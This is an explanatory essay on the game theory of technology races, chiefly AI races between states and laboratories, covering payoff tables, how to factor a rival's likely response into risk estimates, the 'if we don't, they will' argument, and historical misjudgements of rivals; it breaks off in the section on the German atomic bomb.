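# Technology races between rivals: deciding when others will also act, and the case for talking to them about shared dangers

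## What makes a technology race a game, and which game it is

A technology race is a contest in which each actor gains by being ahead in a technology and loses by being behind. The actors, or rivals, can be states or firms, and they can be enemies or merely competitors. Britain and Germany raced to build warships before the First World War, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with nuclear weapons during the Cold War. Most recent work on such races concerns artificial intelligence (AI), especially artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do most or all of the intellectual work that people do.

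A technology race is a broader category than an arms race. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), Paul Scharre uses an older definition, which requires abnormal growth in military spending on both sides, above 10 per cent a year against a historical average of 4 to 5. He found no arms race in AI by that test. One estimate, now dated, put American defence spending on AI research at $5 billion in 2020, about 0.7 per cent of the Pentagon's budget. He still thought that states might be racing to adopt AI across their economies, and that believing in a race could lead militaries to cut corners on testing.

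Some technologies could cause a shared disaster, a harm that falls on all actors no matter which of them is responsible. Examples are a pathogen that escapes from one country's laboratory and spreads everywhere, or an AI system that its makers cannot control. An actor that refrains from building such a technology is still exposed if its rival builds it. This leads to a familiar argument for speed, which Katja Grace described in Time in 2023. If a careful laboratory pauses, the argument goes, a reckless one may end up controlling the future.

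Whether that argument works depends partly on a guess about what someone else will decide. Game theory deals with such problems by studying how the choices of several agents combine to produce outcomes. The definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* includes outcomes that none of the agents intended.

### The prisoner's dilemma

The simplest game has two actors and two choices. Each can go ahead, which means developing the dangerous technology now, or hold back. They choose at the same time, without seeing what the other does. A number called a payoff records how good each of the four outcomes is for an actor. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, use these payoffs for a race between two states (the actor's comes first in each cell, then the rival's):

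| | Rival holds back | Rival goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| **Actor holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Actor goes ahead** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A best response is the choice that serves an actor best given what its rival does. If the rival holds back, the actor gets 4 by going ahead and 3 by holding back. If the rival goes ahead, the actor gets 1 by going ahead and 0 by holding back. Going ahead is the best response either way, and game theorists call such a choice a dominant strategy. The same is true for the rival, so both go ahead and get 1 each, though they would have got 3 each if both had held back.

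That outcome is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no actor gains by changing its own choice alone. Mutual restraint is not an equilibrium, because either actor could move from 3 to 4 by breaking it. The mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the game in 1950 and, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row. The game takes its name from Albert Tucker's story of two prisoners.

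An actor in a prisoner's dilemma does not need to forecast what its rival will do, because the forecast would not change its choice. So it matters a good deal whether a given race has these payoffs.

### Adding a shared disaster

Now suppose that if anyone goes ahead, a shared disaster follows with probability *r* and reduces every payoff to 0. Going ahead alone still yields 4 if there is no disaster, so its expected payoff (the average over possible outcomes, weighted by probability) is 4(1 − *r*). The payoffs in the other cells are also multiplied by 1 − *r*, except those for mutual restraint, which carries no risk.

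| | Rival holds back | Rival goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| **Actor holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4(1 − *r*) |
| **Actor goes ahead** | 4(1 − *r*), 0 | 1 − *r*, 1 − *r* |

If the rival holds back, the actor's expected payoff is 3 from holding back too and 4(1 − *r*) from going ahead, so holding back is better once *r* is above 1/4. If the rival goes ahead, the actor's expected payoff is 0 from holding back and 1 − *r* from going ahead. Going ahead is then better at any *r* below 1, because the rival's project has already created the danger and the actor adds nothing to it by joining in.

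Above *r* = 1/4, then, each actor prefers to hold back if the rival does and to go ahead if the rival does. This is an assurance game, also called a stag hunt after a story about two hunters. In the version in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory*, the hunters have lost sight of each other, and each can keep after the stag, which takes two to catch, or settle for a hare. Each would rather share the stag, but a hunter who pursues it alone gets nothing. The game has two Nash equilibria in which neither actor chooses at random. Both hold back in one and both go ahead in the other, and both actors prefer the one where they hold back.

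Here the forecast matters. Let *q* be the probability that the rival holds back. Holding back is worth 3*q*. Going ahead is worth 4(1 − *r*) with probability *q* and 1 − *r* otherwise, which comes to (1 − *r*)(1 + 3*q*). Holding back is the better choice when

*q* > (1 − *r*) / 3*r*.

For an actor to hold back, its rival's restraint has to be about 78 per cent likely at *r* = 0.3, more likely than not at *r* = 0.4, and more than one-third likely at *r* = 0.5. A risk only just above 1/4 therefore changes which game is being played but makes little practical difference, because an actor would have to be nearly certain of its rival's restraint before holding back.

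### Where the threshold comes from

The threshold of 1/4 depends on these invented payoffs. In general, the threshold is the gain from going ahead alone divided by the sum of that gain and the loss from a disaster, both measured against mutual restraint. Here the gain is 1 (4 rather than 3) and the loss is 3 (0 rather than 3). If the disaster were much worse than being left behind, at −9 for example, the loss would be 12 and the threshold would fall to 1/13.

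*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post, applies the same rule to a race for superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability. It responds to the commentator Hunter Ash, who had claimed that the case for mutual restraint fails unless the probability of doom is well above 50 per cent. The post argues that 50 per cent is the threshold only for someone who thinks doom is as bad as winning is good. The threshold falls to 10 per cent for someone who thinks doom is nine times as bad, and to 1 per cent for someone who thinks it is 99 times as bad. A commenter pointed out that the ratio can also run the other way, since a leader who hopes superintelligence will cure ageing might value winning very highly. Two people who agree on the probability of disaster can therefore be playing different games, because they weigh disaster against winning differently.

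*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, reaches a similar division from a different set of payoffs. The country that develops AGI first gets *A*, and the other gets *B*. If both work at the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the cautious country's chance drops to *x*. If either or both accelerate, both bear an expected harm *c* from a more dangerous AGI. A country that accelerates alone therefore gains (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) and loses *c*. When the gain is larger than *c*, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. When *c* is larger, they are in what the report calls a coordination game, with the same two equilibria as the assurance game above. For illustration, if *A* is 10, *B* is 2 and *x* is 1/4, the gain is 2, so the game changes once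 *c* exceeds 2. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also for RAND, likewise finds that adding cumulative risks to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation.

Both calculations assume that the danger is the same whether one actor goes ahead or two, so joining a rival who goes ahead adds no risk. Abraham and colleagues list this assumption among their model's limits, and dropping it can change the answer. Suppose each project carries its own separate probability *r* of disaster, and disaster has a payoff of −9. If *r* is above 1/13, holding back is the best response to a rival who holds back, as before. Once *r* is above 1/10, holding back is also the best response to a rival who goes ahead. Restraint is then the dominant strategy, so neither side needs reassurance about the other. Game theorists call this game harmony.

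*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, lets both things vary. In its model, a racing state that wins has a 15 per cent chance of causing catastrophe, and states have more reason to pause the worse catastrophe would be relative to the value of a safe win. The model's first case is two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all contest, with fairly little uncertainty about what it takes to win. Both race if catastrophe is less than roughly 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. Between roughly 1.6 and 8.9 times, they are in an assurance game, and above that both pause regardless. When one state has a clear lead, the leader can pause while the laggard races to overtake it.

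Those upper results call for some caution, because a pausing state in this model can still win, with a chance of about 18 per cent against an evenly matched racer. Its pause lowers the danger only because it has that chance. "Pausing" here looks more like slow, careful development than a ban.

A race can also give rivals less reason for restraint than a prisoner's dilemma does. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses payoffs under which two reckless players earn 2 each per round and two careful players earn only 1 each. This is a deadlock, because going ahead is each player's best choice whatever the other does, and both are better off when both do it. The experiment also includes a risk that a reckless player loses everything at the end. Over the whole race, two careful players expect 59 each, while two reckless players each expect 68 multiplied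 by the chance of escaping that loss, so mutual care is better once the risk passes about 13 per cent. The risk is private, since each player can lose only its own winnings, but it can still make mutual restraint worthwhile, as a shared danger would.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) calls the race to superintelligence a trust dilemma, another name for the assurance game. *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) denies that going fast is clearly good even for a selfish actor. The arithmetic supports these views if the danger is as large as Katzke, Futerman and Grace believe, but supports their opponents if it is small. Rivals may also disagree about *r*, in which case each will use a different payoff table.

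### When a rival's advance is a reason to hold back

In the assurance game, expecting a rival to go ahead is a reason to go ahead too, whereas in the game of chicken it is a reason to hold back. Chicken is named after a contest in which two drivers speed towards each other. The one who swerves loses face, but if neither swerves, both crash.

| | Rival holds back | Rival goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
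| **Actor holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Actor goes ahead** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

Being left behind now has a payoff of 1, and a race that both enter has a payoff of 0, so an actor whose rival goes ahead does best to hold back. With *q* again as the probability that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 1 + 2*q* and going ahead is worth 4*q*, so an actor should go ahead only if its rival is more than 50 per cent likely to hold back. If neither actor randomizes, the only equilibria are the two in which one goes ahead and the other holds back. A technology race could take this form if one hurried project were tolerably safe but two at once were close to ruinous.

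An actor that mistakes chicken for an assurance game, or the reverse, will send the wrong signals. Showing determination to go ahead makes a rival back down in chicken, but in an assurance game it gives the rival a reason to go ahead too. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a test of AI safety risks built from such games, classifies capability races as a prisoner's dilemma, brinkmanship as chicken and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. These are reasonable examples, but a capability race can be any of the three, depending on its payoffs.

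### What the actors know, and what they can prove

The tables so far assume that each actor knows the other's payoffs. Real rivals have private information, meaning facts that only one of them knows, such as how much it wants to win. In the model in *The Hobbesian Trap* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2011), each leader knows what it would lose by being aggressive but can only guess what the other would lose. Some leaders would be aggressive whatever they expected the other to do, and others only out of fear. Uncertainty about which kind of rival they face can be enough to start an arms race.

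An actor can ask what its rival plans to do, but a promise of restraint is cheap talk, a message that binds no one and does not itself change the payoffs. In all three games, an actor wants its rival to hold back, whatever the actor itself plans to do. Verification means checking, for instance by inspection, whether a rival has kept to an agreement. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum distinguish it from enforcement, which changes the payoffs by making a breach less attractive.

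Verification may be enough in an assurance game, since an actor that is sure of its rival's restraint has no wish to abandon its own. It is not enough in a prisoner's dilemma, because an actor still gains by overtaking a rival that has verifiably stopped. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes, thinks any arms control in a tight race for AGI would be extremely unstable because breaking out is too easy. If a breakout would also be hard to detect, that is a reason for a low *q* even where both sides would prefer restraint.

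Abraham and colleagues note that when a prisoner's dilemma repeats with no known end, patient actors can sustain restraint by threatening to accelerate later if the other side cheats. The threat is weaker in a race for AGI, because the game ends when one side succeeds, and the other can no longer retaliate. In their version of the game, restraint is easier to sustain when AGI still seems unlikely to arrive in any given round and when careful work brings large benefits in the meantime.

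Outside the prisoner's dilemma and other games with a dominant strategy, an actor has to ask what its rival will do and whether it can change that. The calculations above used the same *q* for both of the actor's choices, which assumes that the actor's choice doesn't affect its rival's. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum decline to say whether a state should race against a rival that will race no matter what, because they think no real rival is like that. They think a state that goes ahead makes its rival substantially more likely to do the same.

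## How to put a rival's likely actions into one's own risk assessment

If going ahead makes a rival more likely to go ahead, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think, an actor needs two forecasts of its rival. The chance that the rival goes ahead is *q*₁ if the actor goes ahead and *q*₀ if the actor holds back. These are the response probabilities. (The *q* in the games above was the chance that the rival holds back, so it ran the other way.)

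A risk assessment that covers only one's own project leaves out what a rival may do. A laboratory might estimate that its project has a 5 per cent chance of causing a shared disaster, and assume that the risk would be zero if it did not go ahead. Both figures are too low if a rival is working on the same technology, because the danger is more than 5 per cent if both go ahead and more than zero if only the rival does. *Computational Efficiency in Multivariate Adversarial Risk Analysis Models* (2021) states the general rule that when an intelligent adversary observes a decision, the probability of the event has to be conditional on that decision. The rule is not new, but practitioners often ignore it, even at the highest levels of national security.

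### Case A: both projects are dangerous

The numbers in this case and the next are invented. Suppose that the actor's project has a 5 per cent chance of causing a shared disaster, that the rival's has a 10 per cent chance, and that the two dangers are independent. The rival is 90 per cent likely to go ahead whatever the actor does, so *q*₁ and *q*₀ are both 0.9.

If the actor holds back, the total risk is 0.9 × 10 per cent, or 9 per cent. If the actor goes ahead, the world escapes only if neither project causes a disaster. The chance of that is 0.95 × 0.91, or 86.45 per cent, which leaves a risk of 13.55 per cent. Writing *a* for the risk of the actor's project and *b* for the risk of the rival's, the two totals are

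going ahead: 1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *q*₁*b*)

holding back: *q*₀*b*

Now suppose that the rival is only 30 per cent likely to go ahead if the actor holds back. Going ahead still carries a risk of 13.55 per cent, but holding back now carries only 3 per cent. Going ahead therefore adds 10.55 percentage points of risk, up from 4.55 before. The actor's own project still contributes 4.55 points, and the rival's reaction contributes the other 6. The laboratory that looked only at its own project therefore underestimates the added risk by about half in this case, although its estimate was about right when the rival would act the same way whatever the laboratory did.

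In Case A, going ahead can reduce the total risk only if it deters the rival, as it might in a game of chicken. The deterrence would have to be strong. With *q*₀ at 0.9, going ahead is safer only if it lowers the rival's chance of going ahead to below about 42 per cent.

If the rival has to choose without seeing what the actor does, it cannot react, so *q*₁ and *q*₀ are normally equal. Decision theorists dispute one exception, a rival that reasons so much like the actor that the actor's own choice is evidence of what the rival will choose. If the rival can see the actor's choice first, holding back can be the better choice even in a prisoner's dilemma. With the payoffs used earlier, holding back has an expected payoff of 3(1 − *q*₀) and going ahead has one of 4 − 3*q*₁, so holding back is better if *q*₁ − *q*₀ is more than 1/3.

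However, a rival with the same payoffs would want to go ahead after seeing the actor hold back, since it would get 4 instead of 3. The difference between *q*₁ and *q*₀ must come from something outside the table, such as fear of later retaliation, or from the actor being wrong about what its rival wants.

### Case B: only the first to finish matters

In some races, the first project to succeed may stop all the others, so that only the winner's project imposes its risk. The argument for speed that Grace described seems to assume this kind of race.

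Keep the risks at 5 and 10 per cent, and suppose the actor has a 60 per cent chance of finishing first if both race. The risk from racing is 0.6 × 5 plus 0.4 × 10, which is 7 per cent. If the actor holds back, the risk is *q*₀ × 10 per cent. Racing therefore lowers the total risk only if *q*₀ exceeds 0.7. (The 7 per cent assumes a rival that is certain to race if the actor does. If *q*₁ is 0.9, the figure is 6.8 per cent and the threshold is 0.68.)

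If *w* is the actor's chance of finishing first, the threshold for *q*₀ is 1 − *w*(1 − *a*/*b*). It depends heavily on how much safer the actor's project is than its rival's. With the rival's risk at 10 per cent, racing lowers the total risk only if *q*₀ is above these values:

| Risk of the actor's project | 60% chance of finishing first | 90% chance of finishing first |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.40 | 0.10 |
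| 2.5% | 0.55 | 0.325 |
| 5% | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| 7.5% | 0.85 | 0.775 |
| 10% | never | never |

A large lead is worth little to everyone else if the leader's project is nearly as dangerous as the one it beats.

The calculation so far assumes that the race makes neither project more dangerous, which is unlikely if racing means skipping tests. Suppose that haste raises the two risks to 8 and 15 per cent. The risk from racing is then 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 15 = 10.8 per cent. The risk from holding back against a rival that is certain to go ahead is 10 per cent, because a rival with nobody to beat can work at its normal pace. Racing is now more dangerous at every value of *q*₀.

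That result depends on the rival slowing down when the actor drops out. If the rival would hurry anyway, perhaps because a third competitor is close behind, holding back leaves a risk of up to 15 per cent, and racing lowers the total risk once *q*₀ exceeds 0.72. An actor should therefore consider both whether its rival would go ahead and how.

Both cases include only the probability of disaster. An actor that also fears being left behind may accept a higher total risk to avoid it, and its decision then also depends on the payoffs in the earlier games. But an actor that says it is racing to make the world safer is making a claim about total risk, and the arithmetic above is a fair test of it.

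### "If we don't, they will"

The usual form of that claim is that if one actor refuses to build a dangerous technology, another will build it anyway. Philosophers sometimes call this the replaceability argument. Spelled out, it needs four premises:

1. If the actor holds back, the rival will go ahead.
2. The rival's project would be at least as dangerous as the actor's.
3. The actor's project would take the place of the rival's and not add to it.
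4. Going ahead has no other bad effects, such as making the rival hurry.

If all four premises are true, going ahead does no more harm than holding back, and it does less harm if the rival's project is more dangerous. The argument is valid for anyone who judges actions by their outcomes. However, the slogan includes only the first premise, that *q*₀ is close to 1.

In Case A the third premise is false, because joining in raises the total risk from 10 per cent to 14.5 per cent even when the rival is certain to go ahead. The argument is stronger in Case B, where the actor's project replaces the rival's 60 per cent of the time. It succeeds there when *q*₀ is above 0.7, but fails once the haste figures are included, because they make the fourth premise false.

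The second premise is doubtful when both sides rely on it. Two laboratories could each believe that its own project carries a 5 per cent risk and the other's 10 per cent. Each would then use Case B to justify racing. They can't both be right, and if each project really carries a 10 per cent risk, the world faces that risk whoever wins.

The first premise gets stronger as the number of rivals grows. If each of five rivals is 30 per cent likely to go ahead and they decide independently, the chance that at least one does is 83 per cent. One actor's restraint then has less effect, but may still have some. If that restraint lowered each rival's chance to 20 per cent, the chance that at least one goes ahead would fall to 67 per cent. Assuming independence simplifies the calculation but is probably wrong, since rivals watch each other.

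The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined the argument in his 1975 essay *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*. One of his examples is a scientist who takes a job improving chemical and biological weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if his country did no such research, but says, correctly, that someone else will do the work if he refuses.

Glover thinks it is no answer to the scientist to ask what would happen if everyone did the same. Following David Lyons, he points out that a full description of the act has to include the fact that an equally qualified person would otherwise take the job. Asking about everyone then gives the same answer as asking about one person. If the test leaves out what other people would do, it can lead to terrible decisions. A state in a balance of terror that ignored how other states might react could conclude that it ought to disarm,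 and then be the only one to do so, and be destroyed. On this point Glover agrees with the racer that the likely behaviour of others belongs in the calculation.

He denies that people who use the argument have usually finished the calculation. The scientist could do useful research elsewhere, which his replacement might not have done. Refusing the job might have a small good influence on his colleagues, while accepting it would lend the work some respectability and make him look like a hypocrite if he campaigned against it. If he took the job intending to work as slowly as possible, he would have to keep up a deception that might spread to the rest of his life. Most of this also applies to a laboratory in a technology race. It could put the same money and talent into safety, and it would have more standing to ask others to stop if it had stopped itself.

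Glover pays special attention to side effects he calls spirals, in which the number of people doing something affects how many others do it, and those people influence others in turn. When people sell a currency, confidence in it falls, and more people sell. A race can work the same way if each entrant makes the remaining actors more likely to enter. The difference between *q*₁ and *q*₀ for a single rival may then understate the effect of one actor's choice, because it leaves out everyone who reacts to the rival. Glover admits that it is hard to know where a spiral will start or how quickly it will grow.

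Glover also answers the actor who says its contribution is too small to matter. In his example, a hundred armed bandits each steal a plate of a hundred beans from a different villager. A week later they feel guilty, so each bandit instead takes one bean from every plate, telling himself that no villager will notice. The villagers are just as hungry as before. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of course notes on the essay, explains that Glover counts each small act as a fraction of the harm, not as zero. In the same way, if each of a hundred laboratories runs an independent 0.1 per cent risk of causing a shared disaster, the total risk is about 9.5 per cent, and each laboratory is responsible for roughly a hundredth of it.

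Glover allows that the replaceability argument may hold in some cases. He imagines a scientist with no influence, a large family and hardly any chance of other work, and concludes that if the side effects really are too weak, one should accept the argument. He rejects the alternative, which he names after Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn, who said that the lie may come into the world, but not through him. Glover thinks that someone who follows this principle keeps their own hands clean, but that other people will probably suffer for it.

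Bernard Williams, whom he discusses, was less sure. In Williams's example, soldiers are about to shoot twenty captives, but offer to free the rest if a visitor shoots one. Williams thought it far from obvious that the visitor should accept, because each person has a special responsibility for what he himself does. Anyone who agrees with Williams can refuse to build a dangerous technology even when all four premises are true. For everyone else, the dispute is over the size of the side effects and the values of *q*₁ and *q*₀.

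### Whether a rival's choice has an ordinary probability

It is not obvious that an actor can assign a probability to a rival's decision as it can to rain, because the rival is also thinking about the actor. Kadane and Larkey (1982), in *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*, examined how game theory changes if probability is treated as a personal degree of belief. The actor then gives each of its rival's possible choices a probability, based on whatever it knows, and picks the action with the best expected payoff, so it has no special need for a Nash equilibrium.

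Some familiar distinctions then matter less, such as whether a game has two players or many, but whether it is played once or repeatedly matters more. Kadane and Larkey also thought the approach would separate how people should play from how they actually play, which game theorists often treat as one question.

John Harsanyi, a founder of the theory of games with private information, objected in *Comment—Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games* to ignoring the standard solutions of game theory, which describe rational play among people who expect each other to be rational. He argued that ignoring them throws away important information, and that they can help a player form sensible expectations even when nobody expects perfect rationality.

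Harsanyi's objection is stronger in some games than in others. If the rival is rational and the actor knows that going ahead is the rival's dominant strategy, the actor should expect it to go ahead, and an estimate of 30 per cent would be a mistake. This forecast is useful if the actor has no dominant strategy of its own. In an assurance game, where the actor most needs a forecast, it cannot get one just from knowing that the rival is rational, because two rational rivals may both hold back or both go ahead.

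Kadane and Larkey could reply that a rival's rationality is one more piece of evidence, to be weighed along with its record and its politics. But an actor that accepts their view still needs a way to estimate how likely each of the rival's possible actions is.

### Adversarial risk analysis

Rios Insua, Rios and Banks (2009), in *Adversarial Risk Analysis*, set out a method for filling this gap, with counterterrorism and competition between companies in mind. The method takes the side of one actor and uses only what that actor knows and believes. Banks, Gallego and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)*, describe the procedure at length. For a technology race it would go roughly like this:

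1. The actor lists its own options, its rival's options and the possible outcomes. It estimates how likely each outcome is for every pair of choices, and how much it would like or dislike each one.
2. It looks at the same decision from its rival's side and asks what the rival wants, knows and is able to do.
3. Since it can't be sure of the answers, it gives the rival's aims and beliefs a range of possible values, with a probability for each.
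4. It draws one set of aims and beliefs at random and works out what a rival with that set would do. It repeats this many times. The share of draws in which the rival goes ahead is the estimate. If the rival will see the actor's choice first, the actor runs the exercise once for each of its own choices, which gives *q*₁ and *q*₀.
5. It chooses the option with the best expected payoff.

This example of the fourth step again uses invented numbers, with the earlier table in which a shared disaster reduces every payoff to 0. If the rival sees the actor go ahead, it will too. If it sees the actor hold back, it will go ahead only if it thinks the chance of disaster is below 1/4. The actor doesn't know the rival's estimate of that chance and considers every value between 0 and 1/2 equally likely. Half of the draws from this range fall below 1/4, so the rival goes ahead with probability *q*₀ = 0.5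 if the actor holds back. If the actor goes ahead, the probability is *q*₁ = 1.

With those values in Case B, holding back gives a total risk of 5 per cent and racing gives 7 per cent. But if the actor thinks its rival is less worried, with an estimate somewhere between 0 and 30 per cent, *q*₀ rises to 0.83, holding back gives 8.3 per cent, and racing becomes the safer choice. The actor's own view of the danger stays the same, and only its belief about its rival's view changes.

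#### When neither side can see the other's choice

The calculation is harder if the rival has to decide without seeing what the actor does. The rival then needs its own forecast of the actor, and the actor has to forecast that forecast. Level-*k* reasoning cuts this regress short. A level-0 player does not think strategically. A level-1 player assumes that its opponent is at level 0 and chooses the best response. A level-2 player assumes that its opponent is at level 1, and so on. According to Banks and colleagues, experiments suggest that people rarely go beyond level 2 except in highly structured games such as chess. Banks and colleagues propose that an analyst stop at the level where the information runs out and use a deliberately vague distribution from there.

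For a level-0 rival, the actor can estimate the probability of each option from the rival's record. One standard formula adds a small starting count to each option before taking the proportion, so that a short record can't produce an estimate of 0 or 1. If the rival went ahead on six of eight comparable occasions and the starting count is one for each option, the estimated probability that it will go ahead again is (6 + 1) / (8 + 2), or 0.7.

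Suppose the rival is at level 1 and both sides put the chance of disaster at 40 per cent. The rival will hold back if it thinks the actor is more likely than not to do so. The actor guesses that the rival puts the chance of the actor holding back between 20 and 70 per cent, with every value equally likely. Two-fifths of that range lies above 50 per cent, so the actor estimates a 60 per cent chance that the rival will go ahead. An actor that reasons this way is at level 2.

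The actor may not know how its rival makes decisions, which Banks and colleagues call concept uncertainty. They distinguish it from uncertainty about the rival's aims and beliefs, and from chance in the outcome once both sides have chosen. They deal with it by mixing the models, for example by giving an opponent a one-third chance each of being at level 0, being at level 1 or seeking an equilibrium. An equilibrium-seeker in an assurance game could either go ahead or hold back, so the actor might give it a 0.5 chance of going ahead. Averaging this with 0.7 for a level-0 rival and 0.6 for a level-1 rival gives an overall chance of 0.6.

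On these figures, the rival is 40 per cent likely to hold back. The actor does better by holding back only if that likelihood is above 50 per cent, so it goes ahead. If the rival could see the actor's choice before making its own, it would hold back when the actor did. The actor would then get 3 from holding back and 0.6 from going ahead, so holding back would be its best choice, even though neither side's payoffs or beliefs about the danger had changed.

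#### How far it settles the argument with Harsanyi

Banks and colleagues show that their method, adversarial risk analysis, gives the same answer as Harsanyi's theory when one side moves first and the other sees the move. Harsanyi's theory represents uncertainty about an opponent by treating it as one of several possible types, each with its own aims and beliefs. The random draws in adversarial risk analysis serve the same purpose, and Banks and colleagues present their method as a practical way of specifying the types and their probabilities.

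When both sides choose at once, the two approaches can give different answers because Harsanyi's requires common knowledge, meaning that each side must know what the other believes, know that the other knows this, and so on. Banks and colleagues think this is unrealistic wherever adversaries conceal information, which seems to include a race between secretive laboratories or states. They also say that adversarial risk analysis tends to be less sensitive to errors about the opponent than a Nash equilibrium, because it considers a range of possible opponents rather than one best guess.

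One drawback of this method is that the actor's model can grow exponentially, and the model of the rival's decision inside it will typically be exponentially large as well, according to *Computational Efficiency in Multivariate Adversarial Risk Analysis Models*. A bigger worry for technology races is that the output is only as good as the guesses that go in. In the example above, a modest change in a range that the actor had more or less made up moved *q*₀ from 0.5 to 0.83 and changed the decision. The procedure does at least show which guess the decision depends on, unlike a single hunch about what the rival will do.

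Real decisions also happen in sequence. *Adversarial Risk Analysis* (2013), a study of piracy off Somalia, uses a three-move model in which the shipowner prepares, the pirates decide what to do, and the shipowner responds. A technology race can follow the same pattern if an actor that holds back can start again when it sees its rival go ahead. Holding back is then less risky than it appears in the two-choice games, provided the actor finds out in time.

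### Why a fixed threat probability misleads

Much official risk analysis has tried to avoid modelling the adversary. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Department of Homeland Security adopted methods that multiply three numbers: the probability of an attack (the threat), the probability that it succeeds (the vulnerability) and the damage it would do (the consequence). Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, objected that the formula leaves out correlations between the three numbers and cannot show how best to divide a defensive budget. More fundamentally, he objected to assigning a probability directly to what an intelligent opponent will do. He recommended working out the attacker's best response to each possible defence and using those responses to choose a defence.

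In a technology race, an actor who uses the same probability that the rival will go ahead for both of its own choices is doing the equivalent of treating a threat as fixed. This assumes that *q*₁ equals *q*₀. To meet Cox's objection, the actor must at least estimate the two separately.

The National Academies' *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) was less critical of the framework. It found that treating risk as a function of threat, vulnerability and consequence was suitable in principle for breaking a problem into parts, although it also cited Cox on pitfalls that might invalidate the results. The two positions differ less than they seem to, because a function, unlike a simple product of three fixed numbers, can allow the threat to change with the defence.

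In *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (2011), Brown and Cox dispute the view of Ezell and colleagues that probabilities for terrorism are not fundamentally different from probabilities for natural or engineered hazards. An attacker, unlike an earthquake, can react to the defender's estimates. Brown and Cox imagine a defender who ranks five possible attacks from most to least likely, and an attacker who learns the ranking. The attacker avoids the top two because the defender will be ready for them, and the bottom two because they look unlikely to work, and chooses the middle one. The ranking is then wrong because the attacker saw it. An attacker who is unsure what would work might instead confirm the ranking by picking whichever attack the defender thinks most likely to succeed.

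A rival in a technology race usually wants the technology, not the disaster, so it has less reason than a terrorist to do the opposite of what an assessment predicts. A self-fulfilling estimate is easier to imagine. If a government announces that its rival is certain to go ahead, the rival may reasonably infer that the government is about to do the same.

Secrecy does not remove the difficulty, because the attacker may know things that the defender doesn't. In another example, attack A has a 30 per cent chance of success and attack B a 60 per cent chance, and a successful attack on an undefended target kills a million people. The defender can protect fully against one attack, which cuts the deaths to 100,000, or partly against both, which cuts them to 200,000. B looks better for the attacker, so on a conventional analysis the defender should defend against B.

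But suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether B would work. There is a 60 per cent chance that it would, in which case the attacker uses B, and otherwise the attacker tries A. Defending only against B saves an expected 540,000 lives, while splitting the defence saves 576,000. The defender's figures of 30 and 60 per cent were correct, but the defender was wrong to use its own information to predict the attacker's choice.

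An opponent who knows more is sometimes less dangerous. In another version of the example, the attacker can investigate both attacks and has a 28 per cent chance of discovering that neither would work, in which case no attack takes place.

Brown and Cox doubt that a defender can always find a single correct probability for what an opponent will do. They cite Philip Tetlock's research on political forecasting to support the claim that expert predictions of such things are slightly less useful than random guesses. They disagree with Kadane and Larkey, who hold that an actor can always form a probability, and partly with adversarial risk analysis, which produces one. Brown and Cox suggest listing all the probabilities consistent with what the defender knows and choosing the action whose worst result is least bad.

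Suppose an actor in Case B knows only that *q*₀ is between 0.2 and 0.9. Holding back then carries a risk of 2 to 9 per cent, and racing carries at most 7 per cent. Under the cautious rule, the actor should race, even though holding back would be safer over most of the range. If haste raises the risk of racing to 10.8 per cent, the actor should hold back under the same rule.

Brown and Cox also observe that information has no value if it cannot change the decision. Before putting much effort into studying its rival's intentions, an actor can check whether the answer could change what it does. In Case B without haste, an actor that already puts *q*₀ between 0.3 and 0.6 gains nothing by narrowing the range, because all of it lies below the threshold of 0.7. It would do better to find out whether its own project is half as dangerous as its rival's, since the threshold depends on that.

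## How estimates of rivals have gone wrong

Captured papers, satellites or defectors sometimes reveal a rival's true plans years later, and these can then be compared with what decision-makers believed at the time. Allied scientists in the Second World War feared a German atomic bomb that did not exist. American analysts in the late 1950s expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of missiles, but it turned out to have only a handful. In the 1970s and 1980s, by contrast, Western governments underestimated the size of the biological weapons programme that the Soviet Union was running in breach of a treaty.

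### The German atomic bomb

Physicists outside Germany had good reason to worry. As The New York Review of Books recounts, experiments by Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Germany led in December 1938 to the discovery of nuclear fission, the splitting of atoms that makes an atomic bomb possible. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that uranium might be used to make an extremely powerful bomb. The letter mentioned only thin signs of German interest. Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had taken over, and the son of a senior German official was attached to a Berlin institute where scientists were repeating American research.

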